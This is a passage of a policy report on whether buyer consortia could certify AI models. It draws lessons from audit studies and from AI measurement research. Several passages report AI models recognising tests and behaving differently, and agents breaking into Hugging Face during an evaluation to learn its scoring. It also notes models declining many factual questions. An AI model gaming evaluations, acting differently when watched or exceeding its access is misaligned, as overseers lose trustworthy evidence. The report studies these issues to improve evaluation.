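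*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator among 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat tests.

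Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. In the old reports on dust from boilers, they put 7% of plants above the limit, while repeat tests put 59% above it. They did this by reporting readings just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% in the repeat tests. Under the new system, the share of auditors' dust readings in that range fell to 39%, still above the 14% in the repeat tests.

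The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

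Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new one. The result therefore cannot be due to more honest firms joining the new system. The regulator could not have used certification to decide which reports to believe, because certification applied to the auditor, and the auditor's honesty depended on who had hired it.

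### Which part of the package worked

The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, the common fund, the repeat tests and the extra pay, because every plant under the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would have little effect alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Repeat tests are a weak deterrent if a client can still reward leniency with next year's contract. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the sampling.

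The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. During the first year, reported pollution fell at plants under the new system, presumably because they were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution and that paying for accuracy reduced the underreporting. However, all the auditors in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so anything else that changed for those plants that winter could have caused the jump.

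Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures far from definitive. Most of the benefit went to people who breathe the air and use the water. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the trial does not show that an industry would keep paying into one.

### More rivals, more passes

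New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. After allowing for a car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this rise is equivalent to about one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The first rival seemed to matter about three times as much as the average one.

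Several details suggest that leniency, rather than cleaner cars, explains the higher pass rates near clusters of garages. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and therefore had no customers to lose. Other garages had a reason to be lenient, because an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year and would probably take the repair work elsewhere too. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

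The effect of competition also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this resets some of its internal monitors, and a car with too many reset monitors fails. The rules allowed two reset monitors for cars built from 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A small change in the test procedure may have done more to prevent cheating than the state's inspectors, who carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

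Bennett and colleagues could not observe fraud directly, and they note that competition was not randomly assigned, because garages choose where to open. But the pattern is hard to explain without leniency, and it appeared even though each garage risked losing its licence.

### Who visits the factory, and who pays

Companies that buy from overseas factories often require them to meet a code of conduct on working conditions and hire private auditors to check. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a deployer consortium, because the buyers set the rules. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It counted reported violations of rules on matters such as child labour, minimum wages and fire safety, and compared different audits of the same factory.

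*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when anyone on the team had audited that factory before. Teams with more experience or more in-house training in audit skills found more violations, while all-male teams found fewer. Academic credentials made no significant difference. AI evaluators recruit heavily from universities, but a doctorate in machine learning may be less useful for this work than practice in spotting problems a company would rather not show.

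Nobody repeated these audits, so the counts measure the problems auditors recorded, which may differ from those the factories actually had. A returning auditor might find fewer problems because the factory had fixed them. Short and colleagues controlled for the number of previous audits at each factory, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Buyers usually decided who would pay for an audit. Interviews suggested that they did not base this decision on a factory's record, but they did not make it at random.

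A respected standard does not make up for a poor audit. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a non-profit's standard for working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited, trapped some of the workers.

### A seal that attracted the wrong applicants

In the early 2000s many websites displayed seals from TRUSTe, a private certifier of online privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined whether certified sites were safer than uncertified ones. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed. The software also installed each site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, these ratings classed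 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without one.

Edelman argues that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and could get one easily, because TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined its applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to show reliably that its sites were safer than average. Both certifiers charged the sites they certified, up to $7,000 or $8,000 a year, so being paid by those sites cannot explain the difference between them. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

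TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every site had to change something before receiving one. Both accounts could be true, because if the worst sites were the keenest to apply, TRUSTe could have improved every one of them and still had a below-average membership. The two measures also differed, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even so, a consumer who trusted a site because of its seal was more likely to be wrong than one who trusted a site without a seal.

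### Where the evidence disagrees with the theory

The results mostly fit the prediction that evaluators become lenient when the parties they judge can choose and pay them. The two quantities that matter most in the honesty condition are the gain from a false pass and the chance of exposure. The Gujarat trial reduced the first and raised the second, and auditors became much more truthful. New York's garages behaved like the competing agencies in the credit ratings model.

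The evidence on fees fits Strausz's theory less well. The theory implies that certifiers stay honest because they have large profits to lose. In Gujarat, auditors under the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but taking all the samples cost them about 26,000 more. The average auditor therefore probably earned slightly less than when it skipped measurements, but still became more honest. A fee that covers the work may be enough to keep auditors honest if someone checks their results.

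The theory also accounts for little of the effect of auditors' skill. An auditor who cannot recognize a violation will pass the factory even without a bribe, and Short and colleagues' findings on training and experience suggest that this is common. Because AI evaluation methods are new, honest mistakes could easily be a larger problem than bribery.

Users also did not punish a bad certifier as quickly as the theory assumes. Edelman estimates that the share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006. Sites kept paying for the seal, presumably because enough visitors still trusted it.

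The supply-chain audits are also evidence against the prediction that buyers won't pay to protect outsiders. Clothing and electronics brands pay for checks that protect factory workers, who are not their customers. After a building collapse in Bangladesh killed 1,100 workers in 2013, global retailers agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety in their suppliers' factories. They did so because reporters and activists could connect a brand to a particular factory. Companies that buy AI models would face less of this pressure, because few people will blame an airline that uses a model for bookings if someone else misuses the same model to build a weapon.

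### What a consortium could copy

The consortium, not the developer, should choose the evaluator. Random selection from a qualified pool is the cleanest method because it leaves nobody to lobby. The developer could object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor, but it would need to give its reasons and could not name a replacement.

A common fund should pay evaluators a fee fixed before the work starts. Fixing the fee does not help if the developer can still choose the evaluator. New York fixed the price of vehicle emissions tests, and garages competed on leniency instead. The fee also has to cover the full cost of the evaluation, or evaluators will skimp on work that nobody checks.

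Re-testing needs a second team that does not compete for the same contracts. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could not audit the plants in the trial, so they could not win clients by contradicting or protecting the original auditors. An AI consortium could use university groups the same way. It would also have to require developers to keep the tested version of the model available, since re-testing a newer version could not show whether the first evaluator had been accurate.

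There will be so few AI evaluations that re-testing a fifth of them would not be enough. An evaluator that tests five models a year would have one re-tested on average, and none in about a third of years. Repeating part of every evaluation would be better. If a second team reruns 200 randomly chosen test items and disagrees with the first on 5% of them, the consortium can estimate the true rate of disagreement to within about three percentage points. The consortium should publish that rate for each evaluator. It could also pay a bonus for accuracy, but with care, because an evaluator paid to agree with a re-test has little reason to try an unusual attack that the second team might not reproduce.

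It is harder to decide how often to rotate auditors. The supply-chain study supports using auditors who are new to a site, but it also supports using experienced ones, and learning how a developer's systems work takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where auditors need that time. Keeping one veteran on an otherwise new team may not help, because even one returning auditor was associated with fewer reported violations in the factories. Rotation is also no substitute for the other measures, since Gujarat already required it under the old system, when auditors misreported 29% of readings.

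Finally, the consortium should repeat Edelman's comparison on its own certificates. A certificate is informative only if safe products are more likely to get it than unsafe ones. Because there are only a handful of leading models, establishing this would take years, but the consortium could at least record serious incidents in the same way for certified and uncertified models, and publish both sets of records.

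### From smokestacks to AI models

Most of these remedies deal with auditors who could find the truth and chose not to report it. Chimney dust has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second reading could expose a false one. But if two AI evaluators use the same inadequate test, they will agree and both be wrong, as Samsung's in-house laboratory and an independent one might have been about the Note 7's batteries.

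Re-testing also depends on the product behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how the carmaker installed devices that could detect when a laboratory was testing a car and change the car's behaviour. An honest re-test would have produced the same misleading result as an honest first test.

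The small number of qualified AI evaluators causes separate problems. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to take part than there were plants to audit. If only two teams can competently test a model for biological risks, and one of them consults for its developer, only one team is left and the assignment cannot be random. Re-testers may be former colleagues of the evaluators they check, or hope to work for them. Developers can also still shop for a lenient evaluator when there are few to choose from. In New York, the largest increase in leniency came when a garage went from having no nearby rival to having one.

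Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, propose getting around the shortage by appointing audit firms from a pool according to their expertise. This is less neutral than a lottery, so whoever makes the appointments needs to be independent of the developers. Their proposal draws on nine American audit regimes, including those for aircraft and radio devices, where they found public bodies more involved when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. For AI, they would have public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave much of the rest to private evaluators. They did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked, so they have argued for this proposal but not tested it.

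The largest difference between Gujarat and a consortium is authority. A court had ordered the Gujarat audits, and a regulator that could shut plants down imposed the new system. Even so, about 30% of the plants submitted no report in a given year. An AI developer would have to agree to let someone else choose its evaluator, and the developers with the most to hide would be the least willing. Consortium members would therefore need enough buying power to insist on random assignment. They would also have to act on the evaluators' findings, since the Gujarat plants that cut pollution were mainly those the regulator was likely to punish.

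## Measurement studies: whether an AI model can be tested as a handset is

Re-testing exposes a bad evaluator only when two honest evaluators would reach the same verdict, as they should when measuring chimney dust or a phone's transmit power. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that much of this agreement carries over to AI models when the questions are easy and have known answers, but that evaluators often disagree about what counts as a pass when judging whether a model is safe.

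### Standards without a limit

A laboratory can fail a phone that transmits at 26 dBm because 3GPP specifies 23 dBm and a tolerance. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) noted that in late 2024 there were no standards of any kind for evaluating general-purpose AI models. It called for future standards to protect four qualities: a result should be true of the test itself (internal validity) and hold outside it (external validity), and other people should be able to reproduce the test and run it on their own equipment.

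In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices for benchmarks in which software scores a model's answers to a set of questions. The draft describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and names deployers among its intended readers. In July a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU published advice for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). This advice leaves out most of safety evaluation: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

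Europe has a law but still lacks many of the technical standards meant to support it. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, were so far behind that in October 2025 they took exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted one in July 2026, but it covers how a company manages quality in its work (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* points to a voluntary code of practice. The code asks developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, which is a requirement on the test rather than the model.

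None of these documents sets a result at which a model counts as safe. Government institutes saw how difficult it is to set one when they tried to agree on verdicts for particular tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The testers had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A refusal counted as a pass if the task was malicious and as a fail if it was harmless, so the verdict depended on how the testers had classified the task. Their first grading instructions listed only ways to fail, and they had to rewrite them because some good outcomes were being graded as fails.

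Paskov and colleagues also warn that a rigid standard could do harm in a field whose methods change this quickly. They propose a standing group of experts to keep revising it. 3GPP revises its tests too, but the meaning of a decibel has not changed since 1987.

### Right once, right sixteen times

Even when the correct answer is agreed, a model may not give it every time, because its output is partly random. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all, and collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models.

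The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The five best averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would pass only about 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The models did better because their errors clustered. On average across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. But failing one question barely predicted failure on its variants. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

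Laboratories measure a phone's transmit power at only three frequencies in each band, because they can reasonably assume that a transmitter that meets the limits at those frequencies will also meet them in between. A certifier can't assume that an AI model that passes a test with one wording of a question will pass with another. Two laboratories that paraphrase a requirement slightly differently could therefore reach opposite verdicts, even if each could reproduce its own result.

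The exam is deliberately harsh. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, and individual people got 90.8% of the originals right, so most people would not manage sixteen in a row either. The exam also measures reliability, not safety, but it has some value for buyers. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 when the test required consistency, a difference that a deployer comparing headline scores would probably miss. Scores also depend on the reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the sixteen-answer measure with its longest reasoning and 35.3% with little, so a certificate would have to name the setting along with the model.

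### Three hundred thousand clean trials

A company can live with a model that sometimes miscounts mugs. Failures that empty a customer's account have to be far rarer, and rare failures take a great many trials to rule out. As with Samsung's batteries, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the model's failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

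(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 clean trials, a tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. The tester needs about 300,000 clean trials to say that it is probably below 1 in 100,000. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 trials with no second failure to make the same claim.

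A consortium could easily afford 300,000 trials if each were a short exchange costing ten cents, for a total of $30,000. If each were a long agent task costing $10, the total would be $3 million. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations would still fail about ten times a day at a company that handles a million conversations daily.

The formula also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes that the trials are independent. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that repeated answers to the same question are far from independent. If a tester asks 30,000 questions ten times each, and each question always gets the same result, the 300,000 trials count as only 30,000 and the bound is 1 in 10,000. Grading errors also add to the work. A grader that misses 30% of failures raises the requirement to about 430,000 trials, and one that wrongly flags 1% of good answers leaves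 people with at least 3,000 transcripts to read.

The trials must also resemble real use, so the method does not work for deliberate misuse. A criminal searches for a request that gets past the safeguards and then reuses it, and no number of random trials without a failure can put an upper limit on that risk.

Deployers are better placed than any other sponsor to measure ordinary accidents, because they see real use. Forty companies that each logged 10,000 tasks a month would together log 400,000. They would have to pool records that contain customers' data, agree on what counts as a failure, and use the same version of the model. They would also have to restart the count whenever the developer replaced that version.

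### When several institutes run the same test

The most direct evidence on whether two evaluators would agree comes from a pilot in autumn 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot. On school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams shared their code and found that their software extracted the final answers differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After the corrections, the model scored 96.2% in Singapore's test.

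That result is hopeful because engineers closed most of the gap within weeks. On a reading test for which each team wrote its own instructions, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, although no team had made a mistake. The American team had worked harder to get the best out of the model. A certifier would have to specify how much effort teams must make, because in a test for a dangerous capability the team that tries least gets the most reassuring score.

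In the later exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, two AI models and human annotators judged the same agents' behaviour in nine languages. The AI verdict differed from the human one in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the AI judge. The AI judges were usually more lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter. Some agents started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which human annotators marked as a fail and some AI judges marked as a pass. The true disagreement may be larger, since the annotators could see the AI verdicts while they worked.

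Automated grading works much better when questions have definite answers. *Humanity's First Exam* also used an AI model to mark answers, and a second model that reviewed the answers marked wrong flagged only 3% of them as possibly defensible. The trouble with safety verdicts therefore probably comes more from vague requirements than from the use of an AI judge.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that on two widely used benchmarks scored by AI judges, only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variation in scores came from the system under test. On three of the four benchmarks it analyses, a single judge's scores never met the usual standard of reliability, however many questions the tester added. Adding a second judge helped more than adding questions. On the fourth benchmark, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 153.

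Seah and colleagues also had agents attempt each cybersecurity puzzle ten times. One model had mixed results on 57% of the 79 puzzles in one set, solving them in some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. However, most of the settings the institutes varied, including the instructions and the available tools, had no significant effect on average success. A consortium might therefore get stable averages from a reasonably specified test even if results on individual puzzles changed between attempts.

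OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, an exercise sometimes taken as an example for the industry. Each company ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, and both relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. OpenAI (2025) did not aim for an exact comparison. It had developed some of its attack prompts against its own models and then reused them on Anthropic's, which might have had different weak points. In one test of resistance to such attacks, Anthropic's models matched OpenAI's o3 only after the researchers allowed for grading errors. In tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. This prevented some false statements but also withheld many useful answers, and without a specification nobody can say whether it should count as a pass.

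eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's team as calling the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature". Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the team found o3 and o4-mini roughly in line with Anthropic's own models. The exercise showed that rivals can give each other access to their models, but not whether two evaluators with the same instructions would agree, because the companies used different tests.

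The government exercises provide less evidence on this than the number of participants suggests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed all three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and translated others, but there is no record of it running a model. A deployer consortium could easily end up with the same arrangement, with one or two large members running the tests and the rest supplying questions and trusting the results.

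### Tests that a model recognises or has already seen

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can leave an evaluator with little usable evidence. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) reports that because a Claude model recognised the tests, one outside evaluator did not expect to learn much about its alignment, meaning whether the model's aims match its developer's intentions.

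If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its result can overstate or understate the danger. In the joint exercise on agents, a few agents remarked that they were in a simulation, and some then took the harmful action while advising against it in the real world. Those failures may overstate the danger. If a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test, the result is a false pass, and the transcript may look exactly like a safe model's.

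Models may also try to work out how a test is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers. Results from such a test therefore partly reflect the models' efforts to get a good score. OpenAI was also slow to recognise what had happened. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Hugging Face had already noticed and stopped the break-in by the time OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation, five days later.

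Published tests have a more mundane weakness because their questions end up in the data developers use to train the next model. If every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark, as an interviewee suggests in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), or the models may be that good, and the score alone does not show which. The Next Web (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models exhaust in months. It also quotes Armadin, a security firm whose agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks.

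The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back 432. NIST started a programme in August 2026 that tests models on hidden data, beginning with image analysis, as Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. Questions are hard to keep secret because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers. A consortium would need a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions.

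Fresh questions can also be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments also bid for them. A test with 40 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million and would lose much of its value once the questions became public.

### Four models in seven weeks

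Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that pace, Google would release at least six more models in the 110 days that phone manufacturers get before a new test becomes compulsory.

*Humanity's First Exam* ran into the same problem. Question writing ended in late July, and when the paper was published in November, 16 of the 18 models it tested were newer than the questions. The paper had used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to calibrate the exam, but Google withdrew that model and redirected its users to a successor before the evaluation began. A deployer with a certificate for Gemini 3.5 Flash would then have been running its product on a model the certificate did not cover.

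Consecutive versions of a model can differ a great deal. On the sixteen-answer measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The score improved this time, but nobody could have known that without rerunning the test.

Rerunning the exam need not take long, because software can quickly collect and grade the 3,264 answers required from each model. The slow steps are the ones that need people, such as expert attacks on the safeguards, arguments over borderline verdicts and a committee's decision. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach explicit conditions to each finding and let it lapse when those conditions no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring in between. Deployers would therefore receive something closer to an ongoing service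 than a one-time certificate.

A consortium could also require developers to keep a certified version available for, say, a year. Many deployers would like that anyway, since an unannounced change can break their products. But the certified version would keep its weaknesses, including any that attackers discover after certification.

### Certifying a process, a use or a minimum

Defenders of the consortium idea can reply that a consortium could certify a developer's practices, a model's fitness for one narrow use, or its compliance with a minimum standard, without having to certify that the model is safe. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue for something similar in European standards. They think AI is hard to standardise because it behaves randomly, changes over its lifetime and lacks mature tests. They recommend layered standards because most AI systems are parts of larger systems.

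A process certificate stays valid when a developer releases a new version. Auditors could check that the developer tests each version before launch, tells customers about incidents and gives notice before withdrawing a model. Deployers lack some of these safeguards today and could benefit from them soon. But a process audit may miss poor engineering. Huawei passed every process requirement in its first NESAS audit, within about a year of a report that counted the unsafe functions in its code. Auditors would need the right to choose a release themselves and trace it through the developer's records, as the British engineers did with OpenSSL.

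Measurement works best for narrow uses. Suppose a group of insurers wants a model that reads the amount claimed from a standard form, with fewer than one error in 1,000. The requirement is clear, the forms are available, any competent clerk can recognise a mistake, and about 3,000 error-free trials on different forms are enough. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST published a draft framework in August 2026 to help organisations build such tests for their own purposes. The insurers' test result would apply only to that job, so they would have to pay for another test for the next one. It would also be little guide to how the model handles a form in which somebody has hidden instructions to it, because random sampling does not cover such attacks.

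Minimum baselines make the best use of imperfect tests, because a confirmed failure is strong evidence even if a pass is weak evidence. A consortium can reject a model that reveals customers' passwords without claiming that models that pass are safe. Some groups have started to write such minimums. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) cites version 1.0 of a minimal standard for safeguards from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. As with NESAS, buyers may read more into a pass than the scheme guarantees. A consortium could reduce this risk by replacing the word "pass" with a statement such as "no failures in 3,000 trials of this version, at this setting, on this date".

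With these narrower certificates, a deployer's purchasing department could compare suppliers on consistency, its compliance officer could show a regulator or insurer that the company had chosen carefully, and its operations team could plan for updates. The certificates would be of little use to a director who asks whether the model might help a stranger make a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of testing. Answering these questions would require evidence from inside the developer, such as training records and internal incident reports, which a buyers' test of the finished model does not produce.

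## AI evaluation by deployers and mixed consortia so far

By early December 2026, no group of deployers was known to run a scheme in which a leading AI model could lose customers by failing a safety test. Existing groups do some of this work. Some companies lobby together, American banks have tried out one powerful model before the public could, and telecom operators publish scores for how well models understand telecoms. A few other schemes bring together deployers, developers and testing firms.

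### Coalitions that speak for deployers

America's AI Deployer Council comes closest to the proposal in membership, with seven large buyers and no developers. So far it has acted as a policy advocate, launching with an open letter that set out a policy agenda. Mills, who reported the launch, mentions no tests, voting rules or fees.

The council also hopes to persuade a sceptical public that AI is useful. Its adviser John Bailey said deployers and developers both needed to do better at "surfacing the real benefits". Developers share this aim, and a body that promotes AI would find it awkward to announce that a popular model had failed.

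In June 2025 eight companies that build AI into their products, including Salesforce, Atlassian and Docusign, formed an earlier group of this kind, the AI Integrators Council (Axios, 2025). It too aimed to influence policy. Its members sell software containing models they buy, so a poor evaluation of a model would also reflect badly on their products.

The second large coalition grew out of disaster planning. According to Utility Dive, nine companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) in February 2026. They included JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, the insurer AIG and the telecom companies AT&T and Lumen. Federal agencies had lost staff and funding, and the founders wanted to coordinate more of their own protection. Their first plans covered questions such as who makes decisions when a cyberattack and a natural disaster hit the same region at once.

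AI became a larger part of this in July, when JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, started calling other chief executives. Private Banker International reports that the outreach covered more than 40 companies in finance, energy, water, telecommunications, airlines and other sectors. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) says it had already "drawn" more than 40, which sounds as though they had joined. Both accounts rely on Reuters, and the more cautious reading is that Dimon and the alliance had approached the companies. FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’* reports that the leaders aimed to settle the expanded group by the end of 2026 and pass its views to the Trump administration.

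The group aims to reach a common understanding of how companies use AI, what risks it brings and which safeguards they need. An agreed list of safeguards could become the first draft of a consortium's requirements, so this is a more promising start than lobbying alone. But as of August, the alliance had not disclosed any results of the outreach.

The ACI's leaders want to pick infrastructure companies with enough resources to contribute to its projects as members, while consulting smaller ones. This is a sensible way to limit free-riding, but small deployers, which would rely most on a shared verdict, might have no say in what it covered.

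### What the banks tested

Almazora briefly mentions a separate effort by banks to stress-test the most capable AI models for security vulnerabilities, but names no organiser and gives no results. The closest match is the banks' early use of Mythos, Anthropic's model with the strongest hacking skills, but no published account confirms that the two are the same.

Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public and shared it with more than 40 technology and infrastructure companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. JPMorgan was the only bank among them. Anthropic covered much of the programme's cost with $100 million in usage credits. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summoned Wall Street leaders to a meeting, and Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s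 Mythos* (2026) reports that officials were encouraging banks to use the model to find vulnerabilities. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were soon testing it internally.

If this was the stress-testing effort, a developer and a government organised it, and the developer paid. The banks were testing their own systems, using Mythos to find holes before criminals did. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) describes the aim as understanding and preparing for cyberattacks and other risks. Nobody seems to have asked the banks whether Mythos itself was safe enough to release.

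The results reflect that aim. According to the project's summary of its first month, quoted by the consultancy Datos Insights, the partners together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's rate of false alarms better than human testers'. These figures are good evidence that Mythos can find flaws. They also imply that it would be dangerous if attackers had it, but they don't show how well Anthropic's safeguards would keep attackers from getting it.

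The banks have said little publicly. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) wrote in June that five large banks had indicated they had access to Mythos, and complained that the banks had not briefed the committee. Some secrecy is justified because a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but a bank could still report how many serious flaws it found and how quickly it fixed them.

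Authorities have since set up groups to share such information. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) brings large British banks together with regulators and security officials to discuss using frontier AI for cyber defence. It publishes its main findings for practitioners, but these findings create no new regulatory expectations. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes an American group in which developers and providers of essential services will exchange information about vulnerabilities. Deployers in both countries may learn a great deal from these groups, though neither group gives verdicts on models.

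Anthropic still controlled access. According to S&P Global, banks in the eurozone had none on 8 May. FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’* reports that many European and British banks were still waiting two months later, although the programme had added 150 organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic had a good reason to limit the spread of a model that finds security holes. But a developer that controls access can also exclude testers it expects to be difficult, so a consortium couldn't depend on such an arrangement.

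### Telecom operators test what models know

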